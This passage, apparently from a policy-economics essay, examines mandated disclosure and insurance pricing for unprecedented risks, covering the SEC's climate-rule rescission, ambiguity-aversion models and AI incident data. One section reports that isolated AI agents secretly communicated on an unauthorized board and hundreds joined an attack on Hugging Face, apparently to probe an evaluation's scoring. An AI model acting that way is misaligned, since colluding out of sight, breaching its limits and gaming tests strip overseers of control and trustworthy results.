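The SEC's legal argument is that it never had the power to adopt the rule. In the Securities Act of 1933, Congress listed 32 items that companies must disclose when they offer securities, such as their capital structure and directors' pay. Congress also let the agency require "such other information" as is necessary or appropriate in the public interest or to protect investors. The SEC now reads this phrase as covering only information comparable to the listed items. It adds that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance, and that Congress has declined to pass bills on climate disclosure.

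Dewey (2026), in *SEC Climate Rescission*, calls this a narrow reading of the agency's authority. The wording of the statutes gives critics of that reading some support. The phrase "of comparable character" comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and applies when the SEC replaces an item that doesn't suit some class of companies. The SEC's power to add items under the 1933 Act has no such phrase.

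If courts accept the narrow reading, it will also limit what a future SEC can require companies to disclose about AI. The incident reports that Strauss and colleagues propose might still be allowed, because their proposal defines an incident by its effect on the business. A duty to report dangers to the public would be much harder to defend.

The policy argument starts from materiality, which Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure*, calls the "North Star" for disclosure rules. In *Statement Of Commissioner Mark T. Uyeda On The Rescission Of Climate-Related Disclosure*, Uyeda (2026) points out that companies already have to report material climate matters in several parts of their filings, including the risk factors and the financial statements. The 2024 rule limited many of its duties to material information, but the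 SEC says this saved companies little work because a company has to measure its emissions before it can tell whether they are material.

Supporters of the rule told the SEC that standard reports would help investors compare companies and value them more accurately. The SEC replies that the reports would rest on inconsistent and often speculative assumptions. The reports would also reflect both how exposed companies were to climate change and what they did about it. A company with a transition plan would have to describe it, while an equally exposed company without one would have less to report.

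This is a good objection to the SEC's rule as written, but a weaker one to mandates in general. A rule that made every company report on the same scenario, as Armour and colleagues want, would remove much of the inconsistency, though it would cost more.

The SEC also claims that no earlier rule was nearly as broad as this one, and that it does not generally require such detail about a single factor. But since 1997 it has required many companies to report figures for market risk, such as how much they would lose if interest rates or exchange rates moved. The difference is that markets price currencies and bonds every day, so companies have plenty of data to calculate those losses. That suggests that requiring numbers where there are data to support them is a better principle than avoiding special mandates altogether.

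### What the rule would have cost

The SEC estimates that rescinding its climate disclosure rules would save 6,766 companies a combined total of about $4.9 billion a year over ten years. For a smaller company, the recurring cost would have been about $733,000 a year. If that figure is right, a company with $10 million in annual profit would have spent about 7% of it on climate disclosure.

More than half of the $733,000 is for the notes to the audited accounts, which would have covered costs such as past losses from severe weather. Scenario analysis, the part that would have described an unprecedented future, accounts for only $63,000. Most of the cost therefore came from the part of the rule that would have built up a loss record, so an objection to the total cost is only a weak objection to scenario analysis.

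The total is probably too high. The agency assumed that all companies of a given type would save the same amount, although it acknowledges that a company that runs no scenario analysis and sets no climate targets would have had lower costs. It also cites a report that more than half of the companies in the Russell 3000 share index already disclose their own emissions, so these companies would save less without the rule.

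A bigger problem is that the SEC puts no dollar value on what investors would lose. It concedes that without the rule some investors could find it harder to account for climate change when valuing companies, and would have to spend more time collecting information from scattered sources. Without an estimate of those losses, a $4.9 billion saving doesn't show that rescission is worthwhile.

The agency argues that investors who want climate information should pay for it themselves, because a mandate makes all shareholders subsidize the strategies of a few. This is reasonable if only a few investors benefit. But if a thousand funds each pay to find out which factories stand on a flood plain, they duplicate work that the company could do once. They may not be able to find out at all, since some companies gain by staying silent.

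Finally, the SEC wants more companies to go public. The number of companies that file reports with the SEC fell from 9,656 in 2004 to 7,902 in 2024, and the agency cites research suggesting that the cost of disclosure is one reason. The climate rule never took effect, so it can't have caused that fall, but it could have made the problem worse if it had.

### Guesses that look like measurements

The objection that disclosure can mislead readers is stronger for events that have never happened. If a law required an AI developer to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the company might write 0.1%. Readers of its securities filing could mistake that for a finding, even though ten years without a catastrophe would also be consistent with a yearly chance of 10%. An audit could make the estimate even more misleading, because readers might think the auditor had confirmed the number when the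 auditor had confirmed only that the company followed its own method.

This criticism applies to few existing rules, since hardly any require a probability. Investors also have to guess anyway, and a guess that a company publishes with its reasoning is easier to challenge than one hidden in a share price. The danger is greatest when a law requires a single number but no explanation.

A scenario can mislead readers even if it gives no probability. Some commenters on the climate rule told the SEC that a detailed account of a rare loss could make it seem more likely than it is. A company could reduce this danger by stating clearly that a scenario is not a forecast, but it couldn't tell readers how much they were overestimating the likelihood.

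Critics also worry that long reports make important information harder to find. In 1976, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in *TSC Industries v. Northway* that companies afraid of being sued might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the SEC's climate rule, told the agency that an "avalanche" of immaterial climate information would distract investors from what they need to know about an investment.

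The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the much broader argument in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure fails so often that lawmakers should largely give it up. For a mandate to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to explain it well, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it. A failure at any stage defeats the purpose. Even a short, clear notice competes for attention with all the others people receive. Lawmakers keep passing mandates because they cost the government little and offend few people, and when one fails, lawmakers tend to ask for more disclosure.

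Most of their examples involve ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, such as patients and borrowers. Share prices are different, because a few professional investors who read a filing carefully can move the price for everyone. But their expertise helps only if the filing contains information they can use. Twenty pages about AI catastrophe with no test results leave an analyst in much the same position as a borrower who can't follow the terms of a mortgage.

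The general duty doesn't prevent overlong disclosure either, as the length of Anthropic's risk factors shows. A short mandatory table of test results and serious incidents might be easier to use than ten more pages of warnings.

### Regulation by disclosure

Opponents also object that disclosure rules can change how companies behave without anyone voting on the change. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on Proposed Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, Peirce says that such rules in other jurisdictions have changed what companies make and how they make it. She argues that Congress gave the SEC no authority to use disclosure as a "lever of change". In her view, mandatory disclosure should serve the interest in financial returns that investors share as a class despite their many differences. Uyeda calls the climate rule an attempt, "under a cloak of disclosure", to influence how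 businesses operate.

The SEC's climate disclosure rule would have put some pressure on boards. A company would have had to describe any oversight of climate risk by its directors, even if the risk was immaterial, and few boards would want to have nothing to report. The rule might also have discouraged useful work. The SEC says some companies might have abandoned climate targets, or decided against trying scenario analysis, to avoid disclosing them.

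Disclosure rules unavoidably have some influence on conduct. A company that has to publish its executives' pay may think harder about what it pays them. The SEC accepted in 1975 that such rules could affect conduct indirectly, but said that it could not require disclosure solely for that purpose. Many supporters of AI reporting openly say that they want to change conduct.

The objection that elected legislators never voted for a disclosure mandate is strong when an agency stretches an old law to impose one, but it doesn't apply to SB 261 or SB 53, because California's legislature passed both.

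### Cochrane's argument about horizons

The economist John Cochrane denies that climate change is a measurable financial risk over any period that matters to a bank regulator. In *The Fallacy of Climate Financial Risk* (2021), he argues that regulators can assess threats to banks for perhaps five years ahead. He says the climate will change little in that time, and that ordinary bad weather has never brought down a modern financial system. Beyond that period, he argues, nobody knows what banks will own. He gives the example of the banks that failed in 2008, which did so because of recent mortgage investments rather than decisions made decades earlier.

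Cochrane also considers the possibility that new policies or technologies will ruin fossil fuel companies. Other industries have declined without causing a banking crisis, though their shareholders lost money. He suspects that the real aim of climate financial regulation is to cut off money for fossil fuels when voters won't approve a carbon tax. He thinks people who want to reduce emissions should argue for that openly.

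Chenet and colleagues agree with Cochrane that nobody can calculate the long-run financial losses from climate change. They conclude that regulators should act before they can measure the danger, whereas he concludes that it isn't their role to act on it. Which view is right depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly or waiting too long, and on whether central banks or elected politicians should decide which industries get credit.

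Both sides think banks have too little capital. Cochrane has long argued that banks should fund themselves with far more of their shareholders' money, which would absorb losses from any source, including sources nobody has thought of. Chenet and colleagues would require more capital specifically for fossil fuel loans. If the only aim is to protect banks from an unknown shock, Cochrane's proposal has the advantage, because nobody needs to predict where the shock will come from, but it does nothing to reduce emissions.

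His argument is less persuasive as a reason not to inform investors. A regulator may be right to ignore what happens to a bank after five years, but much of a share's value comes from payments decades away. The argument also applies poorly to AI, because the dangers that developers describe could become serious suddenly and within the life of an ordinary bank loan.

### Can a state compel a forecast?

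The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts usually review other compelled speech more strictly, requiring the government to show a closer fit between the requirement and an important goal.

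The business groups that challenged SB 261 argued that it makes companies take part in a political controversy. A company can calculate emissions from its fuel use largely with fuel bills and standard conversion factors, and someone else can check the result. But in a climate-risk report, the company has to say which possible futures threaten it and how seriously it takes them, so two honest companies with the same factories could give opposite answers.

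In August 2025, a federal district court refused to block either of California's climate disclosure laws. It treated the required reports as commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely, and thought the state's interest in giving investors reliable information probably justified the laws. The Ninth Circuit disagreed about SB 261, largely because it requires predictions and opinions, but let California collect figures for companies' own emissions.

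The same objection could apply to Item 105, which also makes companies publish predictions and opinions. If no government can compel a forecast, the general duty that opponents of special mandates prefer may be unconstitutional too. However, courts have traditionally given governments more freedom to regulate what companies tell people who are buying their securities, and SB 261 applied to companies that weren't selling any. A court might therefore allow a required warning in a prospectus but strike down a requirement to publish the same warning on the company's website.

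This could matter for SB 53, which isn't a securities law either. Some of its duties concern facts, such as whether outside evaluators tested a model or whether a serious incident occurred. The required summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more open to challenge, because they contain judgments about what a model might do. Requiring companies to send such judgments only to the government may not save the requirement. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. The assessments were confidential, but the court still reached that conclusion.

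California would have some good answers. The children's law made businesses judge whether content was harmful, while SB 53 is mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 also lets developers set their own thresholds and describe their own methods, and several of them published similar documents before the law required them to. The Ninth Circuit's decision on SB 261 is preliminary and concerns a different statute, so it doesn't settle whether SB 53 is constitutional.

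Cautious legislators could require developers to disclose test results, failed safeguards and near misses, but not their opinion of how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody can check that opinion against a loss record. Without it, though, investors and insurers would have to make their own estimates, and they know less about the model than the developer does.

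## Whether a price can be formed without a loss record

Investors and insurers who have to make their own estimates of an unprecedented danger can always produce a number, but it is harder to say whether anyone else should trust it. Economists have worked out how people might trade when they do not trust any single probability estimate, and insurers have quoted prices for poorly understood dangers for decades.

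### From one probability to several

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices follow certain rules of consistency acts as if they had given every event a probability. Suppose a share will pay $100 in a year, or nothing if a disaster happens first. Ignoring interest and any dislike of risk, a trader who would pay up to $99 for it acts as if the chance of disaster were 1%. She can set a price this way for a share exposed to any danger, even one with no loss record.

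A trader can follow Savage's rules, which require her choices to be consistent with one another, and still have inaccurate probabilities. Two traders who follow the rules can therefore value the same share at $99.90 and $90, and if the disaster has never happened, neither can prove the other wrong.

Many people also make choices that no single probability can explain. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and the second holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. People tend to choose the first urn when offered a prize for drawing black, and again when offered the same prize for drawing white. But anyone who thinks black is less likely in the second urn must think white is more likely there, and so should choose the second urn when betting on white.

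In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler published a model that fits this behavior. Their decision maker considers a set of probabilities, works out the expected value of a choice under each, and judges the choice by the lowest result:

value of a choice = the lowest expected value under any probability in the set

She therefore judges a bet on black as if the second urn held few black balls, and a bet on white as if it held few white ones. She has no such worry if she splits her stake between the two colors, because then she wins the same amount whatever she draws. One of the model's main assumptions is that people like combining bets this way, or at least don't mind it.

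Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices meet their conditions acts as if she had such a set of probabilities. But the set describes the person, and the theory doesn't specify which probabilities a sensible investor should include. A long loss record can narrow the set, but when a danger is unprecedented, two cautious investors may use completely different sets, just as Savage's traders may use different probabilities.

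### A gap where cautious investors don't trade

Dow and Werlang's *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (1992) applied a closely related model to investing. The investor starts with cash and can buy an asset or sell it short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. In standard theory, there is exactly one price at which she does neither. In their model, an investor who dislikes ambiguity does neither over a range of prices.

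Suppose the investor thinks the chance of disaster for the $100 share is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%. As a buyer, she fears that it is 5%, so she bids at most $95. As a short seller, she fears that it is only 0.1%, so she wants at least $99.90. Between those prices, she does nothing. A disclosure can move both figures:

| What she has learned | Chance of disaster | Highest bid | Lowest price for a short sale |
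|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1% to 5% | $95 | $99.90 |
| Test results that narrow the range | 1% to 2% | $98 | $99 |
| A new way to fail, adding up to 3 percentage points | 0.1% to 8% | $92 | $99.90 |

The test results shrink the gap from $4.90 to $1, while news of another way to fail widens it to $7.90. The disclosure can still be useful when it widens the gap. If she had overlooked that danger, she was overconfident and her original range was too narrow.

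Dow and Werlang's result doesn't determine the share's price, because somebody has to own the share. An owner who judges everything by the worst case would sell at any price above $95. If every investor is equally cautious and considers the same range, the price falls to $95. *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* (Rigotti and Shannon, 2005) uses a different rule, under which people prefer a change only if it is better under every probability in their set. An owner who follows this rule has no reason to sell for less than $99.90, and a new buyer still won't pay more than $95, so nobody trades at prices in between. Ambiguity can therefore lead to a definite but pessimistic price or to no particular price, depending on how cautious investors treat what they already own.

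Real markets also include investors who are sure of their opinions. Suppose enough optimists believe that the chance of disaster is 0.2%, so the share costs $99.80. The cautious investor won't buy at that price, and she won't sell short either, because the optimists might be right. Once the test results convince her that the chance is at least 1%, she will sell short at any price above $99, which pushes the price down.

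This seems to be the best theoretical argument for disclosure without a loss record. The test results made her confident enough to bet against a price that was clearly too high, even though they didn't give her the correct probability. By the same argument, if a disclosure makes cautious investors less sure of what could happen, they trade less, and the people with the firmest opinions have more influence on the price.

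Even a confident short seller may not hold her position for long. At $99.80, she loses 20 cents a share in any year without a disaster. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year, she loses money in 99 years out of 100 on average, and her clients may lose patience before a disaster occurs.

*The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) extends Dow and Werlang's result from assets with positive payoffs to losses, so that it also gives the lowest premium a cautious insurer will accept. For a $100 loss with a chance of 0.1% to 5%, that premium is $5. An equally cautious customer who assumes the same range would pay up to $5 for cover, so a deal is just possible. A customer who thinks the chance is at most 3% will pay no more than $3, so there is no deal.

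The second case may be more common. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, asked people with economic training, including professional actuaries, to price insurance both as sellers and as customers. Participants disliked ambiguity more when they priced as sellers. That difference could prevent a sale even when the customer would pay more than the expected loss.

### News of unknown quality

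The example of the test results assumed that the investor knew how to interpret them. Epstein and Schneider (2008), in *Ambiguity, Information Quality, and Asset Pricing*, argue that when cautious investors don't know how reliable a piece of news is, they assume the worst. They treat bad news as reliable and good news as unreliable, so bad news moves the price more.

An example with colored balls in Epstein and Schneider's 2004 draft applies equally well to a safety test. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI model has a dangerous flaw. A test gives the right answer 60% of the time, whether or not the flaw is there. The chance of a flaw falls to 40% if the model passes and rises to 60% if it fails.

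Now suppose investors know only that the test is right between 57% and 67% of the time. If the model passes, the chance of a flaw is between 33% and 43%, and the cautious investor uses 43%. If it fails, the chance is between 57% and 67%, and she uses 67%. A pass lowers her estimate by only 7 percentage points, while a failure raises it by 17.

She also lowers her valuation of the company before the test. A pass and a failure are equally likely, so she expects to put the chance of a flaw at either 43% after a pass or 67% after a failure, which average 55%. She already treats the company as if the chance were 55%, although she still thinks it is 50%. According to Epstein and Schneider, investors can't remove this kind of discount by owning many shares, as they can with ordinary risks that affect only one company.

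If they are right, a law that makes AI developers publish test results of unknown reliability could lower the share price of a safe developer. Legislators could partly avoid this by also requiring developers to report the test's quality, such as how often it missed flaws that the testers had planted.

Epstein and Schneider support their model with the behavior of the stock market after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Share prices fell when the market reopened on September 17, kept falling for a week and then gradually recovered. Epstein and Schneider argue that investors suddenly had to interpret news about terrorism and foreign policy, which they weren't used to doing, and took the bad news especially seriously. Their model can reproduce this pattern, but one episode isn't much evidence. Some investors may have sold because they needed cash or had become less willing to take risks.

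### What underwriters do

Insurers behave much as these models predict, though they set premiums by rules of thumb. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports a survey of actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers (who insure other insurers). All three groups wanted considerably higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous or its size was uncertain.

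Some of the actuaries wrote down how they arrived at their prices. One, pricing a $100,000 loss with an ambiguous probability of about 1%, multiplied the expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70 and rounded up to $1,450, which is 45% more than the expected loss. Another, pricing a $100,000 loss with a probability of 35%, asked for $35,000 when the probability was well established and added 25% when it was ambiguous, with the note "Conf factor". These are two people's notes rather than averages, but the American insurers whom Cabantous and colleagues later surveyed added a similar amount.

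The charge for ambiguity can grow as a policy passes through an insurance company. The actuary recommends a pure premium, and the underwriter decides what to charge. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that the underwriter may not realize the actuary has already added one. If each adds 25%, the customer pays 56% more. Reinsurers may add their own charge.

Insurance managers have reasons to be this cautious even if their shareholders want them to take more risk. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a manager whose company fails may never get a comparable job. Some insurers also set a limit on their chance of insolvency, and they reject or charge more for any policy that would take them over it. An insurer that doesn't know the probability of a large loss can't be sure of staying within such a limit.

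Insurers sometimes refuse to quote a price. In the early 1990s, the United States had about 1.5 million regulated underground tanks of petroleum or hazardous chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter were leaking, but few insurers offered cover. An insurance consultant told Congress that "it is an unknown risk and we really don't know what to expect".

Leaks were common, but nobody had inspected most of the tanks, so insurers couldn't tell which ones leaked. Cleanup could cost anything from $7,500 to more than $1 million. A test cost about $1,000, which many owners didn't want to pay. A law that made owners test their tanks and report the results would have given insurers most of the information they needed, so the tanks are a good case for mandatory disclosure.

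The surveys provide less support for pricing an AI catastrophe, because they asked about hypothetical policies and gave insurers a probability or a range to start from. The first actuary added 45% to account for doubt about the 1% estimate. If nobody knows whether the probability is closer to 0.1% or 10%, a 45% surcharge covers little of the possible error.

### Building a probability from parts

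Insurers have three main ways to estimate the chance of a disaster that is missing from their own records.

Insurers use catastrophe models to price storms and earthquakes. A typical model simulates thousands of years of hurricanes, places them on a map of insured buildings, and estimates the damage at each wind speed. Suppose that in 10,000 simulated years, a hurricane hits a particular town in 50 of them and does $2 billion of damage each time. The total of $100 billion, spread over 10,000 years, gives a pure premium of $10 million a year for the town, even if no hurricane has ever hit it. The evidence for the model comes from storms elsewhere and from the physics of the atmosphere.

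*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. With a list of which businesses use which model, a risk modeler could estimate the total loss to those businesses if one of the three companies failed for a week. But the modeler could not simulate how often that would happen, because AI has no equivalent of the atmospheric physics used to model storms.

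The US Treasury already collects estimates of this kind for terrorism. Each year it describes a hypothetical attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate what they would lose. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose similar exercises for AI disasters. The program that includes the terrorism exercises costs $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would probably be good value.

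The exercise would mainly help insurers estimate the size of the loss. Carpenter and colleagues say underwriting discipline plays down the least plausible catastrophes and would calm excessive fears. This doesn't follow from the exercise they describe, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers estimate only its cost, which they could do carefully even for a disaster that has almost no chance of happening.

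The second method, expert elicitation, is to ask specialists for probabilities. The better versions break the event into steps, test the experts on questions with known answers, and give more weight to those who are usually right. This weighting works well when the test questions resemble the real one. An expert who is good at predicting ordinary software failures may be no better than anyone else at predicting the first catastrophic one.

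When experts disagree, the premium can depend as much on how the analyst combines their estimates as on the estimates themselves. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster at 0.1% and another at 10%. The ordinary average is 5.05%, which gives a pure premium of $505 million. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%, which gives a premium of $100 million. Cabantous and colleagues used a geometric mean to choose the 1% in their experiment. For an expected loss, the ordinary average is right if the analyst thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct. The higher estimate then accounts for nearly all of the premium.

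Cabantous and colleagues also expected insurers to take disagreement among experts as a sign that at least one was incompetent, and a shared range as a sign that the question was hard. If insurers do this, experts could lower a hurricane premium by agreeing on a range before reporting to the insurer, without learning anything new about hurricanes.

### Counting near misses

In the third method, precursor analysis, an analyst counts the events that could have led to a disaster, estimates the chance that each would have done so, and multiplies the two. US nuclear regulators have run such a program since 1979. If a reactor's main cooling pump fails and the backup works, the analyst estimates how likely the backup was to fail as well. Reactor meltdowns are very rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough to have loss records.

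Suppose AI developers report 12 near misses a year, and each had a 0.1% chance of becoming a $10 billion loss:

12 × 0.001 × $10 billion = $120 million a year

Suppose an insurer expects 12 incidents a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The pure premium, which is the expected annual loss, would be $120 million. If the chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the pure premium could be anywhere from $12 million to $1.2 billion. Mandatory incident reports can show how many incidents occur, but not how likely each one is to cause the loss.

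The count is also uncertain, but much less so. After 12 near misses in one year, an observer can be fairly confident that the long-run rate is between about 6 and 21 a year. At 0.1% each, that gives a premium of roughly $60 million to $210 million. A few more years of reports would narrow this range but do little to narrow the hundredfold one.

A developer can learn something about the second factor by testing its safeguards. Suppose two safeguards stand between a near miss and a disaster, and each fails in 3% of tests. If they fail independently, both fail about 0.1% of the time, which gives roughly the $120 million premium above. But an AI agent that gets past the first safeguard may be unusually capable, and so more likely to get past the second. If the second fails half the time in those cases, the chance that both fail is 1.5% and the premium rises to $1.8 billion. A law that required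 developers to test safeguards together and publish the results would therefore be more useful to an insurer than one that required only a count of incidents.

Trout and colleagues say insurers priced commercial nuclear power "remarkably" accurately by the 1970s despite very little data. That is encouraging, but a few decades is too short to verify their accuracy for the worst accidents. Reactors were also much easier to analyze part by part, because an engineer could test a valve on its own and expect the next one of the same design to behave in much the same way.

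### AI incidents as pricing data

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an obvious candidate for a precursor. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

An analyst first has to decide whether this was one near miss or 700. One is probably the better answer, because the agents weren't acting independently. But then it would be wrong to give it the same 0.1% as an incident in which a single agent misbehaved, since 700 cooperating agents could presumably do more damage.

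It is also unclear what the attack implies about the likelihood of worse attacks. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. One analyst might find this reassuring, because the agents weren't trying to damage anything. Another might conclude that if agents will break into a company for such a minor purpose, they could do much worse for a more important one. Two analysts who read the same report could therefore reasonably choose probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

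Even the number of incidents can be in dispute, as in California's case against OpenAI. If each incident had a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, the pure premium would be $270 million for the 27 incidents the company allegedly reported to the public, and over $800 million for the more than 80 it allegedly reported to investors. The two counts may use different definitions. Without a common definition and someone to check the reports, disclosure doesn't reliably supply the number of incidents either.

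Trout and colleagues tried to measure the trend across the whole industry. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The worst incidents became more serious, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

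If incidents per use fall by 80%, the average loss per incident has to grow fivefold to cancel out the improvement. The indexes can't show whether that has happened, because they count incidents, not losses. Trout and colleagues warn that their data are noisy and cover a short period. Several of them, including Trout, work for a company that insures AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI is insurable.

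The record also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, a 64-fold increase over two years. They propose relying less on past losses and more on current tests of each system, and pooling reports of incidents and near misses across companies.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes with losses below about $50 billion. Above that, they expect almost no private cover and think governments would have to bear most of the loss. They see only a marginal role for better data in pricing and managing the largest risks.

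### Restricted models and weak tests

Current tests may not be good enough for this approach. In a June 2026 report, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asked how insurers could price the danger from the most advanced models if independent evaluators couldn't test them (summarized in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, 2026). In April, Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to selected partners because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

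The restriction was sensible for security, but it left insurers dependent on what Anthropic and a few outsiders told them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found it strong at cyberattacks. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well. GPT-5.5 was already publicly available, so an insurer that worried only about the restricted model would have missed a similar danger.

Gallagher Re also objected to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, partly because top models now get nearly everything right. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, scores about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test, so the result hardly helps an insurer tell a safe customer from a dangerous one. Developers also increasingly train models on material from the tests, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

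The tests measure the wrong things for an insurer too. A model can score well and still invent facts or misread instructions when a customer uses it. The tests also don't show whether the same mistake would affect many customers at once, which matters because an insurer can handle 1,000 separate $1 million claims over ten years much more easily than 1,000 in one afternoon.

Epstein and Schneider's reasoning implies that a cautious insurer should give little credit for a high score on a test like this but take a low score seriously. Gallagher Re warned that insurers without independent tests would be "pricing uncertainty rather than risk", and that this usually leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both.

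A developer can try to lower a high premium for AI coverage by disclosing more, but if the insurer excludes AI from its policies, there is no premium to lower. Trout and colleagues report that many insurers have begun to exclude it. They also say that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that did not mention the risk and, mostly unintentionally, charged nothing for it.

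### What would settle the point

An experiment could show whether disclosure gives insurers a common basis for pricing. Researchers could ask 40 underwriters and risk modelers to quote independently for the same AI disaster policy. Half would see only a developer's public documents. The others would also see its incident reports, its safeguard tests and an outside evaluator's findings. If market pricing can work, quotes in the second group should be closer together and fewer people should refuse to quote. If quotes within each group still differed by a factor of a hundred, Chenet and colleagues would have a much stronger case.

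Closer quotes wouldn't prove that the insurers were right, because they might all have used the same model or copied the same well-known expert. The researchers would also need to ask for predictions they could check soon, such as how many near misses developers will report next year and how many of those will cost more than $10 million. After a few years, they could see who had predicted accurately and whether those people had used the disclosures.

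If forecasters could accurately predict $10 million losses from the disclosures, investors would have some reason to trust their predictions of $10 billion losses, though a weak reason if the largest disasters have different causes. If nobody could predict even the smaller losses, investors would have little reason to trust a premium for the larger ones.

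## Whether climate disclosure has changed prices

Share prices are a rougher test than underwriters' quotes, but there are far more of them. Many companies have published their emissions for years, and economists have used the figures to test whether investors pay less for the companies that climate policy would hurt most. A few have also studied what happened after a government made companies report.

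### Carbon emissions and share returns

When investors discover a risk, the share price falls, but later buyers earn a higher return. When the share in the earlier example falls from $200 to $165, its owner loses 12.5% that year, even after collecting the $10 payment. Later buyers earn about 6.1% instead of 5% in every year without a disaster. Economists usually look for this higher return, which they call a premium.

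The best-known evidence comes from *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2019), which combined the returns of US-listed companies from 2005 to 2017 with emissions data from the data vendor Trucost. The data covered about 1,000 companies at first and more than 2,900 from 2016. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies with higher emissions earned higher returns, after allowing for size and other characteristics that predict returns. The table shows how much the yearly return rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in emissions, roughly the gap between an average company and one with higher emissions than five-sixths of the others.

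| Emissions | Higher total | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| From the company's own operations (scope 1) | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| From the energy it buys (scope 2) | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| From suppliers and other indirect sources (scope 3) | 4.0% | 3.8% |

These effects are large. If investors demanded a 6.8% return instead of 5% on a share that pays $10 a year, its price would be $147 instead of $200.

Bolton and Kacperczyk interpret the carbon premium as compensation for risk. They found no premium when they matched companies' 2005 emissions with share returns from the 1990s, when investors probably paid less attention to carbon. In *Carbon Premium Around the World*, a study of more than 14,400 companies in 77 countries, they found premiums in Asia, Europe and North America, and said the premium had been rising.

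However, the US premium depended on a company's total emissions and not on its emissions intensity (emissions per dollar of sales), which Bolton and Kacperczyk found somewhat surprising. Under a carbon tax of $100 a ton, a company that emits 500,000 tons would pay $50 million. That could ruin a cement maker with $200 million in sales but would barely affect a supermarket chain with $20 billion, so investors who feared a carbon tax should worry more about the cement maker. Bolton and Kacperczyk suggest that regulators are more likely to target the biggest emitters, and that intensity is a noisier measure of the risk.

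Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, doubt that a premium exists. More than 70% of the emissions figures in standard US databases are the vendor's estimates. In data for 2005 to 2019, Aswani and colleagues found a strong link between estimated emissions and returns but very little sign of one for companies that disclosed their actual emissions. Bolton and Kacperczyk had reported a link for disclosed emissions too, but Aswani and colleagues could reproduce it only with Trucost's industry categories.

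Trucost's emissions estimates depend almost entirely on the year and on a company's size, sales growth and industry. A link between estimated emissions and returns may therefore be little more than a link between growth and returns. Aswani and colleagues also think intensity, or emissions per unit of sales, is the better measure for a single company, because a company could lower its total emissions simply by splitting in two.

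The carbon premium shows up mainly among companies that disclosed nothing, which seriously weakens it as proof that disclosure works. Bolton and Kacperczyk have argued in response that the premium should be smaller for companies that disclose, since disclosure leaves investors less uncertain. That would fit the theory that cautious investors demand higher returns when risks are ambiguous. But the data would look the same if there had never been a premium. To tell the two explanations apart, economists have to follow companies as they start to disclose, preferably because the law requires it rather than because they have good news.

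### Why the studies disagree

*Understanding the Pricing of Carbon Emissions* (Crosignani, Osambela and Pritsker, 2025) compares seven studies that use similar methods. Three found that higher emissions went with higher returns, three found that they went with lower returns, and Aswani and colleagues found no effect. Both studies that mainly used total emissions found higher returns, but only one of the five that used emissions intensity did.

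Crosignani and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on timing. Suppose a company unexpectedly becomes dirtier, and investors raise the return they require on its shares from 5% to 5.1%. If each share pays $10 a year, its price falls from $200 to about $196. A researcher who compares this year's emissions with this year's returns sees a dirty company whose shares lost 2%. The extra 0.1% a year would take about twenty years to make up that loss. The price fell because investors require a higher return from a dirtier company, but the comparison makes it look as if they don't.

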